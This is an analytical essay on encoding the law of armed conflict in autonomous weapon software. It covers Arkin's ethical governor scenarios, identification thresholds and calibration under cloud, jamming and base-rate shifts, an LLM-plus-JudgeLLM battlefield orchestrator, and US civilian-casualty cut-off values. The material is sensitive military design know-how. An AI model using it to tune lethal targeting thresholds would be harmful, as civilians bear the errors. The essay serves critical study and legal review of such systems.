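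Levels 3 and 4 are therefore identical in practice. An officer who raises a target from 3 to 4 may believe they have accepted more risk to civilians when nothing has changed. Raising it from 4 to 5 removes the limit. If "high" starts at ten expected deaths, the table would treat eleven deaths and a thousand the same way at level 5.

The law has no such top level, because the proportionality rule applies however valuable the target is. The prototype's prohibitions still apply at level 5, so a hospital keeps its protection. An ordinary apartment building loses its protection at that level, because only the table limits damage to it.

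A necessity level is also a poor substitute for military advantage, because it ranks a target rather than a particular attack and can become outdated before the weapon fires.

Besides applying a cap, the governor searches for the least harmful attack. Arkin and colleagues base this search on the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which says that attackers must not intend civilian harm and must actively try to reduce the civilian harm they foresee. This requirement resembles the legal duty to choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm.

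But the prototype's algorithm stops searching too soon to meet that standard. It starts with the most effective option, looks for the least harmful way to use it, and tries a gentler option only if the harm exceeds what the table allows. If the most effective option would cause medium damage and a gentler one would cause none, the software chooses the gentler one at necessity level 2. At level 3 it chooses the more damaging one, because the table then allows medium damage and the search ends there. Raising the level by one has then caused avoidable harm, even though the officer who raised it may only have meant that the target mattered more.

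A designer could fix both problems fairly easily by comparing all the options before choosing and by capping level 5, but someone would still have to decide where to set the cap.

### The cemetery and the convoy

Two of the team's simulated scenarios show how the rules work together. In both, an uncrewed aircraft patrols an area containing two kill zones and has orders to attack enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks. The necessity level is 2.

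In the first scenario, which Arkin and colleagues say they based loosely on a real event, the aircraft finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The control system proposes an attack. The governor records that it has identified the target and that the target is in the kill zone and close to a cultural landmark. The cultural property prohibition applies, so the governor blocks the attack without checking proportionality and reports which rule was responsible.

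This is the right result, but it depends on someone having classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark. The rule's description mentions buildings and historic monuments, and a programmer could reasonably have left cemeteries out. The rule also protects the place rather than the mourners. If the same people gathered in an ordinary field, this prohibition wouldn't apply, and any civilians among them would depend on the software recognising them and counting them in its damage estimate.

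In the second scenario, an enemy convoy is in the other kill zone, with a hospital to the west, a heavily populated apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The checks go as follows:

1. The software identifies the convoy.
2. It finds that no prohibition rules out attacking the convoy.
3. It finds an obligation in the orders: "Enemy convoys must be engaged."
4. It searches for an acceptable attack. It rejects one that would damage the hospital, which would break a prohibition, and it can't accept damage to the apartment building at this necessity level. It then finds an attack that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

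The governor permits that attack. The team explained that no available position would have avoided all civilian casualties and that the target was important enough to allow limited collateral damage.

At necessity level 1, the table would forbid the attack that endangers the taxi. The software would have to look for an option that endangered nobody and hold fire if it found none. At level 3, the same attack would go ahead because the software had already found a way to keep the damage low, but the table would no longer require low damage. If the taxi were parked in a more dangerous spot, or the convoy were closer to the apartments, the software could accept an attack that it would have rejected at level 2.

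So the lives of the people in the taxi depend on whether the level is set at 1 or 2, and the team gave no test for telling the levels apart. It described the necessity of targets on this mission as "relatively low" when it set the level at 2, but as "moderate" when it explained the convoy attack. Two officers using those words could easily choose different levels for the same convoy.

Being close to a cemetery ruled out the attack in the first scenario, but being close to a hospital didn't rule out the attack in the second. The hospital prohibition may cover only attacks that would damage the building, or the hospital may have been beyond a distance limit that the team didn't state. But someone reading only the plain-language rules would probably expect a hospital to have at least as much protection as a cemetery.

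### Settings that the design leaves open

The logic is precise, but much of what it decides depends on values that the design doesn't explain.

| Setting | What the design provides | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| "In proximity" to a protected place | A true-or-false statement with no distance | Whether a landmark 50 metres or 500 metres away blocks an attack |
| Low, medium and high damage | Names without boundaries | Whether one expected death or ten counts as low |
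| Total damage | An estimate that covers casualties and damaged buildings, with no stated exchange rate between them | Whether the software prefers to risk a life or several homes |
| Military necessity level | A rank from 1 to 5 with no test for assigning it | How much harm the table permits |
| Identification threshold | A value for each class of target, set before the mission | How often a mistaken identification passes the first check |

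The identification threshold is calculated separately, and the result depends partly on how many people or objects in the area are lawful targets. The other values need just as much justification. For example, changing "low" from one death to three would change what level 2 permits, even though the wording of the table would stay the same.

The simulations can't help much with choosing these values because the team supplied the facts. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, point out that the governor's case studies assume accurate target identification and include the necessary information in the scenario. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that such accuracy was not yet possible in most situations when they wrote, though they expected machines to surpass people eventually. The scenarios are therefore good evidence that the rules give the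 intended answers when the software is given information about the hospital, the mourners and the taxi, but they provide no evidence about how often it would detect them.

Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, makes two broader criticisms. The first is that designers must choose their rules in advance, so a system built on those rules will struggle with situations nobody anticipated. The second is that no known ethical governor could make the inferences needed to assess proportionality. In the convoy scenario, the prototype produces an answer by looking up a ranking and a damage category that people have defined, rather than by making those inferences.

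According to Nallur, the main advantage of hard constraints is that satisfying them guarantees the system will never reach a particular state, and the system can report which constraint stopped it. For a weapon, the guarantee covers only the protected places represented in its software.

### Attaching constraints to mission steps

The ethical governor blocks a forbidden attack and leaves the planning software or operator to decide what to do next. A group centred on the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university, instead writes the next step into the mission beforehand.

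*Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) represents a mission as a graph of goals, such as searching an area or collecting a sample. Each goal can have three exits. The vehicle takes the "succeed" exit when it completes the goal, the "fail" exit when it has failed beyond recovery, and the "constraint" exit when it recognises that continuing would violate an ethical constraint. The constraint exit can lead to a different goal, and planners can use it to make the vehicle consult a human commander before using lethal force.

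Separating the last two exits is useful because they call for different responses. Suppose an uncrewed boat has orders to inspect a suspicious vessel. If its engine dies, the mission may be over. If a fishing boat drifts between it and the vessel, the goal may still be achievable, but the uncrewed boat should back off and report.

The group models its control system on a ship's crew. Software at the lowest level carries out simple commands such as moving the rudder. The middle level handles tasks such as searching an area, and the top level does the work of the ship's command. The group puts most ethical constraints at the top, in a form that military officers can read as a plan.

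This also makes it possible to check a mission before launch. The group translates the plan into an ontology, a formal vocabulary with logical rules about how its terms relate. The ontology lists the goals that each vehicle "can execute" and the constraints that it "can identify". Software can then test whether the assigned vehicles are capable of the mission and whether any route through it would break a constraint. The test covers every route in the model, including those that a few simulated scenarios could miss.

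But the proof depends on what people enter. Someone can record that a vehicle "can identify" an imminent violation even if its sensors aren't good enough to do so. Brutzman and colleagues also leave developers to describe, outside the model, which conditions count as an imminent violation, so a planner using the method on the convoy scenario would still have to decide how close to a hospital is too close. They also assume that the mission plan has already resolved any conflict between ethical priorities, so the method provides no way to weigh the convoy against the taxi.

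The formal language can cause problems because it treats missing facts as unknown rather than false. Suppose a rule requires every goal involving force to have a constraint exit, and a planner forgets to add one. The software may infer that the exit exists but nobody has named it, instead of reporting an error. The group was looking at a different language, SHACL, to avoid this problem. A legal reviewer who hears that a mission has passed a formal proof should ask how the software handles missing entries.

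### Designs from 2026

Researchers have since applied similar methods to robots that aren't weapons. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026), which concerns robot manipulation, combines a continuous estimate of ethical risk with checks against symbolic rules. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), a condition can trigger an obligation to take corrective action, whereas in the Georgia Tech prototype an obligation was a reason to fire.

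*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broad legal design that includes military uses. A planner would write a mission in the usual format for military orders and pair paragraphs of it with machine-readable clauses. Each clause states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. A legal officer reviews the clauses, and the plan takes effect when an officer approves it. Before the machine acts, a separate check applies the clauses and returns one of three verdicts: allow, deny or escalate to a named commander.

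Unlike the 2009 design, this one has clauses that can express permission directly, so "may" doesn't have to become "must". It also keeps each clause beside the paragraph it implements, which makes a mismatch between the two easier to spot, although it doesn't prevent one.

The escalate verdict also suits the judgement about excessive harm. In the convoy scenario, a clause could deny any attack expected to damage the hospital and escalate any attack expected to endanger a civilian. The commander would then have to decide about the taxi. But escalation needs a working radio link, and if the link fails, the safest default is to treat "escalate" as "deny".

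Blycha and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. Onboard hardware tests each manoeuvre against four clauses, even when the drone has lost contact. The drone loses its authority to continue when it reaches limits set in the plan. But refusing an unsafe manoeuvre is a much easier problem than judging proportionality. Blycha and colleagues leave the application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper and list empirical validation among their open questions.

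Another design, described in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026), keeps the rules in ordinary sentences and uses language models to apply them. When a command arrives, the software retrieves the three most relevant rules from a database and gives them to a language model with the latest information from the drones and ground vehicles. The model proposes an action, and a second check, called JudgeLLM, assesses whether it complies with the rules. In test scenarios at a simulated military checkpoint, the best of four models, Gemma-2B, had a 100% success rate and took about four seconds to respond.

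Plain sentences are easier for officers to write and review than logical formulas, but selecting only three rules creates a serious risk of omitting a relevant one. Part of the search uses Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of words two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The command "Engage convoy near river" and the rule "Never attack medical facilities" share no words, so their Jaccard similarity is zero. The software also compares the wording in another way, but a rule about river patrols could still rank above the one that protects a hospital beside the river. If the hospital rule ranks fourth, the model that plans the attack does not receive it.

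The second check may not catch the mistake, because Solanki and colleagues use the same underlying model for both jobs, with different instructions, and it may misunderstand a rule in the same way twice. The success rate comes from a limited set of simulated scenarios and can't show how often an important rule would go missing from a large database. A simple remedy, at least for prohibitions, is to check all of them every time, as the 2009 governor did with its active constraints.

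## Setting the confidence required to identify a target

The ethical governor's first check depends on an identification threshold, the confidence the software must reach before an attack can go ahead. A higher threshold means fewer wrongful attacks, where the weapon strikes something that isn't a lawful target, but more misses, where it spares something that is.

Suppose a loitering munition searches for air-defence radars in an area with 100 of them and many other objects. With a threshold of 0.6, it attacks 90 radars and 8 other objects. With a threshold of 0.95, it attacks 70 radars and 2 other objects. The stricter setting prevents six wrongful attacks but leaves 20 more radars working. About 3% of the attacks at that setting are wrongful. The share is below 5% because most of the objects that pass score well above 0.95, and the risk is one in twenty only for an object that just passes.

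Mistaken identity kills many civilians even when people choose the targets. Investigators who examined coalition airstrikes against the Islamic State in Iraq found that one in five had killed civilians, according to Just Security, a website on national security law. Some of the dead had been close to a real target, but in many cases flawed or outdated intelligence seems to have led the coalition to mistake civilians for fighters.

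### The exchange rate inside a threshold

Decision theory gives a standard way to choose the threshold. Let p be the probability that an object is a lawful target, A the cost of a wrongful attack and B the cost of a miss, with both costs in the same unit. A correct decision costs nothing. If the weapon attacks, it has a 1 − p chance of being wrong, so the expected cost is (1 − p)A. If it holds fire, the expected cost is pB. Attacking is the cheaper choice when

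(1 − p)A < pB

Adding pA to both sides gives A < p(A + B), so the weapon should attack only when

p > A / (A + B)

If a wrongful attack is 19 times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. Conversely, a threshold of t implies that a wrongful attack is t/(1 − t) times as bad as a miss.

| Threshold | Misses that count as much as one wrongful attack |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 19 |
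| 0.99 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 999 |

Small changes near the top of the scale have large effects. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 makes a wrongful attack count for more than five times as much. A reviewer can do this calculation for any threshold, including one that engineers chose only because it performed well in trials. If the threshold is 0.8, the commander should be willing to say that one wrongful attack is no worse than four missed radars.

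The formula becomes harder to accept when the target is very valuable. If A stays at 19 and a particular radar matters ten times as much as usual, B is 10 and the threshold falls to 19/29, or about 0.66. If the radar matters a hundred times as much, the threshold is about 0.16, and under the formula the weapon should attack an object that is about five times as likely to be something else as to be the radar.

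Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I presumes that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt, with no exception for someone who would be an especially valuable target. Critics of the formula can therefore say that it lets a target's value offset doubt about the person's status, which the law doesn't allow. How far they are right depends on how much certainty the law requires and whether that amount can vary.

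### How sure the law requires an attacker to be

Courts and military manuals mostly use some version of a reasonableness standard. In its 2003 Galić judgment, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that an attacker may not target a person unless the available information makes it reasonable to believe the person is a combatant. A Harvard manual on air and missile warfare sets the limit at the degree of doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hold fire. The United Kingdom applies the presumption of civilian status only in cases of "substantial doubt".

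American forces have used "reasonable certainty" on a rules-of-engagement card for Iraq and "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes. Neither phrase comes with a percentage, and they don't both concern the same question. Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* explains that one of the US conditions concerned whether a particular individual was present, which is separate from whether that individual was a lawful target. A programmer who turns "near certainty" into 0.99 needs to know which question the phrase applied to.

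In July 2023, the United States changed its official position by revising the Defense Department's Law of War Manual. Under the revised Manual, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Commanders may still attack despite some doubt if they act in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target. The department added that it wasn't importing courtroom rules of evidence, and it set no fixed standard of proof. Since 2015, the Manual had denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status, partly on the ground that it would demand more certainty than war allows. The Army's legal school had likewise written, in a deskbook that Lawfare quotes, that the United States didn't apply the presumption to objects as a matter of law. The 2023 wording still appears to be in force,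 since Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, quoted it as current guidance in April 2026.

In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), published on West Point's law-of-war blog Articles of War, Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who teach law at the academy, criticised the change. They point out that the diplomats who drafted Article 50(1) deliberately replaced "presumed" with "considered". The recorded purpose was to avoid confusion with a separate presumption that certain captured fighters are prisoners of war, though some delegations also wanted a rule that soldiers could understand more easily. Nasu and Watts also argue that the treaty rule applies only when there is doubt, whereas the revised Manual makes civilian status the starting point for every decision, which they worry will make soldiers hesitate.

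This difference matters more for software than for soldiers, because a programmer has to choose one version. If civilian status is the starting point, the weapon needs positive evidence before it can attack anything. If the rule applies only in cases of doubt, somebody must define doubt, and an object that the software misidentifies with high confidence will never trigger it.

Michael Schmitt, another West Point law professor, welcomed the revision in a separate Articles of War post. But he rejects a fixed threshold, as he did in Schmitt and Schauss (2019), *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*. He argues that the certainty required depends on the circumstances, and that an attacker may accept more doubt about a more valuable target. The Manual's list of relevant circumstances includes the time available, the danger to friendly forces, the expected military advantage and the risk to civilians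 from a mistake. Under Norway's manual, the degree of doubt is also weighed against the consequences of not attacking.

These considerations roughly match the formula's two costs. The risk to civilians from a mistake belongs in A, and the lost advantage and the danger to friendly forces belong in B. Schmitt adds that attackers should discount the value of a target if the strike may not destroy it or if destroying it may not have the desired effect. Suppose the strike has an 80% chance of destroying the radar, and destroying it has a 50% chance of opening the route the commander wants. B then falls from 1 to 0.4, which raises the threshold from 0.95 to about 0.98. So Schmitt objects to using one number for every attack, but not to weighing the costs.

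He does insist that an attacker must conclude that the target is a military objective. It is hard to see how anyone could conclude that about an object with a 0.16 probability of being one. In 2016, Schmitt, Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman proposed that the presumption should apply at least when most of the evidence points to civilian status or when the officer isn't "fairly confident" that the target is lawful. That would rule out any threshold below 0.5, and "fairly confident" suggests one well above it.

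The critics of the formula are therefore right that it can't set the legal minimum. But a state could decide, as a legal judgement, that no weapon of a certain type may attack on a score below 0.95, and then use the formula only to raise that figure. With A at 19, a radar worth a fifth as much as usual would need a score of about 0.99, and one worth a hundred times as much would still need 0.95.

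### What a calibrated score promises

The formula uses the true probability that an object is a lawful target, but the weapon has only a score from its software. The two match if the scores are calibrated.

To check this, testers run the software on objects whose identity they already know and sort the results into bins by score. In each bin, they compare the average score with the share of correct identifications. The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages these gaps and gives more weight to bins with more objects:

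ECE = Σ (objects in bin ÷ all objects) × |share correct − average score|

A low ECE can hide a large calibration error among the scores high enough to permit an attack. Suppose testers show the software 1,000 objects. It scores 950 of them below the threshold, and those scores match the results exactly. It gives the other 50 a score of 0.95, which is above the threshold, but only 35 are lawful targets. The gap in that bin is 0.25, and the bin holds 5% of the objects, so the ECE is 0.0125. A supplier could truthfully report a calibration error of about 1% for a weapon that would choose an unlawful target in three attacks out of ten. A reviewer should ask for the gap at and above the threshold and the number of test objects used to measure it, since rare errors take many trials to measure.

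Calibrated scores can also be useless for identifying targets. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Accuracy* that a program can be calibrated even if it gives every input the same score. If 10% of the objects in an area are radars, a program that scores every object at 0.10 is calibrated but can't tell a radar from a bus. Testers therefore need to measure how well the software distinguishes radars from other objects, as well as how well it is calibrated.

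### Why calibration fails when conditions change

Testers can establish calibration only for conditions like those of the test. To examine other conditions, Lehmann and colleagues had 16 image-recognition models classify scenes from four collections of satellite and aerial pictures. They added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the pictures at five levels of severity.

On clear images, the models were right 84% of the time on average, and their ECE was about 0.04. Accuracy fell to 34% at the middle level of cloud and 15% at the highest, where the models' ECEs ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Motion blur degraded performance less than cloud did, and sensor noise degraded it more. Almost all the models became overconfident, which is dangerous in a weapon because wrong answers can then pass a confidence threshold.

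Good calibration on clear images also did not predict which models would cope best with cloud. Lehmann and colleagues compared the models' rankings before and after adding cloud, using a measure on which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. At the middle level of cloud, the result was 0.07. A ministry that chose the best-calibrated product on a clear test range would have learned almost nothing about which product to trust in bad weather.

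The usual repairs didn't solve the problem. One is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a constant to make its scores less extreme. Because the engineers had chosen the constant using clear test images, it didn't help at the middle level of cloud, where the average ECE of models trained on satellite or aerial images was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Averaging the scores of five versions of a model's final stage helped somewhat. A method that represents uncertainty more explicitly roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

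These figures should not be applied to any weapon, because the clouds were synthetic, the categories weren't military, and the researchers trained only the last stage of each model. But earlier work found a similar pattern. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a finding by Ovadia and colleagues that calibration can deteriorate even while accuracy partly survives, so a quick accuracy check in the field could miss the problem. Studies agree less about averaging several models. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that Ovadia and colleagues found such averages stayed calibrated as conditions changed, a better result than Lehmann and colleagues obtained.

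Researchers are also trying to prevent this overconfidence during training. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) describes a method that discourages a model from relying on fine image detail, which changed conditions tend to alter. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (October 2026) reported a method with a lower ECE than most alternatives at every level of distortion in two standard image collections. These improvements are useful, but an error lower than that of rival methods may still be too high, and everyday test images differ greatly from images of a battlefield where the enemy is trying to fool the camera.

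Some changes don't affect the image at all. On February 28, 2026, a strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed at least 175 people, many of them children. The US military initially assessed that its own forces were probably responsible. Kumar reports that, according to a preliminary investigation, officers had drawn up the target coordinates from outdated intelligence. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, but satellite images show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2016. No autonomous weapon chose this target, but one that compared a clear image with the same outdated record could recognise the building correctly, give it a very high confidence score and still attack a school.

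Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that when forces use AI to help choose targets, their duty to verify a target must include checking that the AI is accurate and reliable. If that is right, a state needs calibration evidence as part of showing that it took feasible precautions. Such evidence may be scarce. Lehmann and colleagues reviewed 152 papers presenting models for satellite and aerial data, and none reported a measure of calibration for the model's confidence.

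### The same score where lawful targets are rarer

A calibrated score can become wrong when lawful targets are rarer than they were in the test, even if the weather, the camera and the software's ability to distinguish targets stay the same.

Suppose testers calibrate the software in an area where 1,000 of 10,000 people, or 10%, are lawful targets. The software gives a score of 0.95 to 190 of the lawful targets and 10 of the other people. Since 190 out of 200 is 95%, the score is calibrated.

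Now the weapon goes to an area where only 1% of people are lawful targets, or 100 out of 10,000. If the software scores each group as before, it gives 0.95 to 19 of the lawful targets and 11 of the others. A person who scores 0.95 now has a 19 in 30 chance of being a lawful target, or about 0.63.

The general calculation is easiest with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A probability of 0.95 is odds of 19 to 1. The base rates of 10% and 1% are odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 99. The correction multiplies the old odds by the ratio between the new base-rate odds and the old ones:

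new odds = 19 × (1/99) ÷ (1/9) = 19/11 ≈ 1.73

new probability = 1.73 ÷ (1 + 1.73) ≈ 0.63

If 0.1% of people are lawful targets, the same score corresponds to a probability of only about 0.15 that the person is one. Software that scores a whole population, as Israel's Lavender system reportedly did in Gaza, is especially prone to this error because most people in any population are civilians.

The relative weight of a wrongful attack and a miss changes with the probability. A commander who approved a threshold of 0.95 believed that it weighted a wrongful attack at least 19 times as heavily as a miss. In the second area, the same setting permits attacks that make sense only if a wrongful attack is less than twice as bad as a miss. To restore the intended standard there, the commander would have to raise the threshold on the uncorrected score to about 0.995.

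Nobody knows the base rate precisely, and it can change when a unit leaves a village or refugees arrive. Letting staff correct scores upward is also risky. If they believe that half the people in a district are fighters, the calculation turns a score of 0.70 into more than 0.95. A person whose original score fell well short of the threshold would then pass it because of where he lives. Correcting upward is as mathematically valid as correcting downward, but a presumption of civilian status means little if a low opinion of the whole district can overcome it. A cautious rule would lower scores where lawful targets are rarer than in the test and never raise them where they seem more common.

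### Alternatives to a single cut-off

With a single cut-off, the weapon either attacks or holds fire. Designers can give it other options, each of which reduces some errors but has drawbacks.

**Abstaining.** The weapon can decline to classify an object that it can't identify and leave it alone. Abstaining means missing some targets and perhaps wasting a flight, but it needs no radio link, so it still works under jamming. Getting the software to abstain at the right time is difficult. Lehmann and colleagues tested a rule that discarded each model's least confident 10% of answers. As the images got worse, the benefit shrank to nothing, because many of the wrong answers had high confidence scores. A designer would do better to base abstention on something else, such as whether an image is unlike anything in the training data. Methods for detecting such images exist, but Lehmann and colleagues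 regard it as an open question whether they would lead to better-calibrated predictions.

A drone can seek more information by circling for another look or using a different sensor. If the new evidence is independent of the old, the existing odds are multiplied by how many times as likely that evidence is for a lawful target as for anything else. An object with a 0.80 probability of being a lawful target has odds of 4 to 1, so reaching 0.95, or 19 to 1, requires an observation at least 4.75 times as likely for a lawful target.

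Pieces of evidence often aren't independent. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and both his snipers and his machine-gun team reported enemy movement. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. Like those three sources, two cameras that view the same decoy through the same smoke can agree on a false conclusion, and software that multiplies their odds will calculate a very high confidence that the evidence doesn't justify.

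Repeated looks also raise the risk of attacking a civilian vehicle if the weapon fires the first time the score passes the threshold. If the vehicle has a 1% chance of passing on any one look, and the looks are independent, 50 looks give the weapon about a 40% chance of attacking it. The software therefore has to combine all the looks, including those that counted against an attack. Looking again takes fuel and time, during which the target may escape or civilians may arrive. Onboard sensors keep working under jamming, but the weapon loses access to pictures from other aircraft and to updated lists of protected sites.

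**Tightening the threshold.** The weapon could require a confidence of 0.95 in clear weather and 0.99 in haze, or raise the requirement as its last update from headquarters gets older. It can do this without a communications link, and the loss of contact can count as a reason for caution. However, the weapon would pass up many lawful targets in poor conditions, and an enemy could protect radars with smoke. A higher threshold also doesn't help if the software scores wrong identifications above 0.99, so designers need a limit beyond which the weapon stops attacking altogether.

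**Referring the case to a person.** HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes decision-support software for a submarine that can't classify a boat as military or civilian. The software warns the user that its confidence is too low and prompts the user for help. A coloured overlay shows that a harpoon on board raised the military score, and the user can see that the vessel is a fishing boat. The example is an illustration, not a trial, and comes from companies and researchers who favour such tools, but it shows how a person with time to look can resolve a case that the software can't.

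They don't always have time. The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new text raises the possibility that the speed of future war will require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official said a human remains in the loop for critical decisions. People also make mistakes, as Ramos did. He still opposes handing over the decision in close combat, though he thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped him.

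The earlier calculation can also include the loss from referring the decision to a person. Let C be that loss, including the delay and the risk that a radio signal reveals the drone's position, and assume that the person always answers correctly. Asking is the best choice when C is less than both (1 − p)A and pB, which means that p lies between C/B and 1 − C/A. If A is 19, B is 1 and C is 0.2, the weapon should hold fire when p is below 0.20, attack when p is above about 0.99 and refer the decision when p is in between.

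When communications are jammed, the weapon cannot ask a person. If the software then picks whichever of the two remaining options has the lower expected loss, it returns to the single threshold of 0.95. It would have referred an object that scores 0.97 to a person while the link worked, but now it attacks, although nothing about the object has changed. Enemy jamming has in effect lowered the standard of identification that protects civilians nearby.

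To avoid this, designers can keep the threshold for unaided attack at 0.99 and make the weapon hold fire on everything it would have referred. An enemy can then shield some radars by jamming the link, so commanders will be tempted to ask for an exception. A reviewer should find out whether the software contains such an exception, because the threshold used in tests with a working link may not apply when the link is lost.

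## Setting a limit on expected civilian harm

A weapon can identify a radar correctly and still kill the family next door. To prevent that, designers also need a setting that limits how much civilian harm the weapon may risk in a strike.

The closest precedent is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which US forces used until 2018. If staff expected a strike to cause more civilian casualties than this number, the commander had to ask a higher authority for approval. Moving such a number into a weapon's software is complicated because people applied the original value and it never defined what was lawful.

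### How staff estimated casualties

Staff compared the cut-off value with the result of a procedure called collateral damage estimation. The main public description is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction from the top of the US military. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2009 edition boils the procedure down to five questions:

1. Can I identify the object, with reasonable certainty, as a lawful target?
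2. Are there civilians, protected objects, involuntary human shields or serious environmental hazards within range?
3. Can I reduce the harm by attacking in another way and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilians do I think the attack will injure or kill?
5. Would that harm be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and do I need to refer the decision upward?

Analysts answer these questions through up to five increasingly detailed levels of analysis, and usually stop at the first level that rates the risk "low". Only the fifth level estimates the number of casualties, so a strike that passes earlier gets no such estimate, although some risk remains. For instance, a strike can pass at any of the first three levels even if an unprotected person standing in the open would have a chance of just under 10% of being seriously wounded.

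At the fifth level, analysts estimate how many people are in and around the affected buildings, using different figures for day, night and special events. They add up the expected casualties and round the total up to the next whole number. Rounding matters most when the cut-off value is zero, because an estimate of 0.1 becomes 1 and the decision goes to a higher authority.

The estimate includes injured people as well as the dead, so a programmer who treated the cut-off value as a number of deaths would loosen the limit. If strikes injure three people for each one they kill, treating a limit of four casualties as four deaths would also allow 12 injuries, for a total of 16 casualties.

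### A rule about who decides

Under the 2015 instruction, the President or the Secretary of Defense sets the value for each operation, usually in the rules of engagement. If they don't, the commander responsible for the region may set one. When an estimate exceeds the value, the command must forward the target to the Secretary or the President, unless they have delegated the decision.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff add that nothing in the procedure changes a commander's rights or obligations under the law of war, so a strike below the value can still be unlawful. With a value of five, a commander would not have to ask anyone before an attack likely to injure four people, but the attack would be unlawful if its only purpose was to destroy an empty truck. If the target is important enough, a strike above the value can be lawful. The fifth question in the 2009 edition makes it easy to confuse whether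 a strike is lawful with who must approve it, because it covers excessive harm and the level of approval in one sentence.

In an autonomous weapon with no link to a commander, the cut-off value would determine whether to fire rather than who decides. If the estimate exceeded the limit, the weapon could only hold fire or break the limit. Holding fire is safe enough for civilians, but the greater danger comes from strikes below the limit. A human commander still had to judge whether the harm from such a strike was excessive. A weapon that fires whenever its estimate is low enough skips that judgement, unless the commander made it at activation for the worst strike the limit would allow.

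Lawyers also disagree about which harm the proportionality test covers. Luigi Daniele, a law professor, argues that civilian harm is "incidental" only if it is the lesser, side consequence of an attack. Opinio Juris' *What We Are Really Arguing About* (2026) replies that this misstates the law, contradicts what states do and would not work in operations. If Daniele is right, a strike expected to kill one low-ranking fighter and 20 civilians could fail before anyone asked whether the harm was excessive, even though a fixed limit of 30 expected civilian deaths would allow it.

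### From 30 to zero

The history of the values comes largely from Defense Daily, a trade publication that interviewed several people who had worked with them. One of those people, retired Air Force colonel Peter Gersten, traces the idea to October 7, 2001, the first day of the US war in Afghanistan, when a drone crew believed it had found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar. A military lawyer refused to allow a strike because the four people around Omar might have been civilians. Gersten maintains they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and the US never caught him.

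US Central Command, which ran the war, later held a conference to agree on limits in advance. In Gersten's example, a commander with a limit of six who saw four people near a target could go ahead with the strike, and the lawyers would have to stand down.

The limit for the invasion of Iraq in 2003 was 30. For much of Barack Obama's presidency it was zero for most targets, until the government relaxed the rules at the end of 2016. The limit also varied with the target. Gersten said it would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden but was typically zero for a low-level commander. He described how the limits arose in Afghanistan but gave no general value for that war.

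A value of zero did not rule out strikes that would probably harm civilians. During the campaign against the Islamic State in 2015 and 2016, Gersten sometimes asked Central Command for a value of 14 or 15. He said that its head, General Lloyd Austin, told him every time to do what he thought best. Officers may have asked only when they had a strong case, or the request may have become a formality. Either way, anyone who knew only that the value was zero would have misjudged how much harm commanders could accept.

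A cut-off value of zero did not prevent mistakes either. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes a coalition strike at Hatra, Iraq, that killed civilians. The military's own report found that the strike had violated a cut-off value of zero.

### What the estimates left out

A limit on expected harm can control only the harm that the estimate includes. According to the 2015 instruction, the method assumes that weapons work as designed. It does not count people who happen to walk or drive past, or the effects of secondary explosions, such as those of stored ammunition or fuel.

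These omissions can matter more than the choice of limit. On March 17, 2017, a US airstrike in Mosul targeted two snipers on the second floor of a building. According to the military's investigation, the strike set off explosives that the Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. The officer who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside, and the investigator concluded that he would not have approved it if he had known. A lower limit would have made no difference, because nobody expected those deaths.

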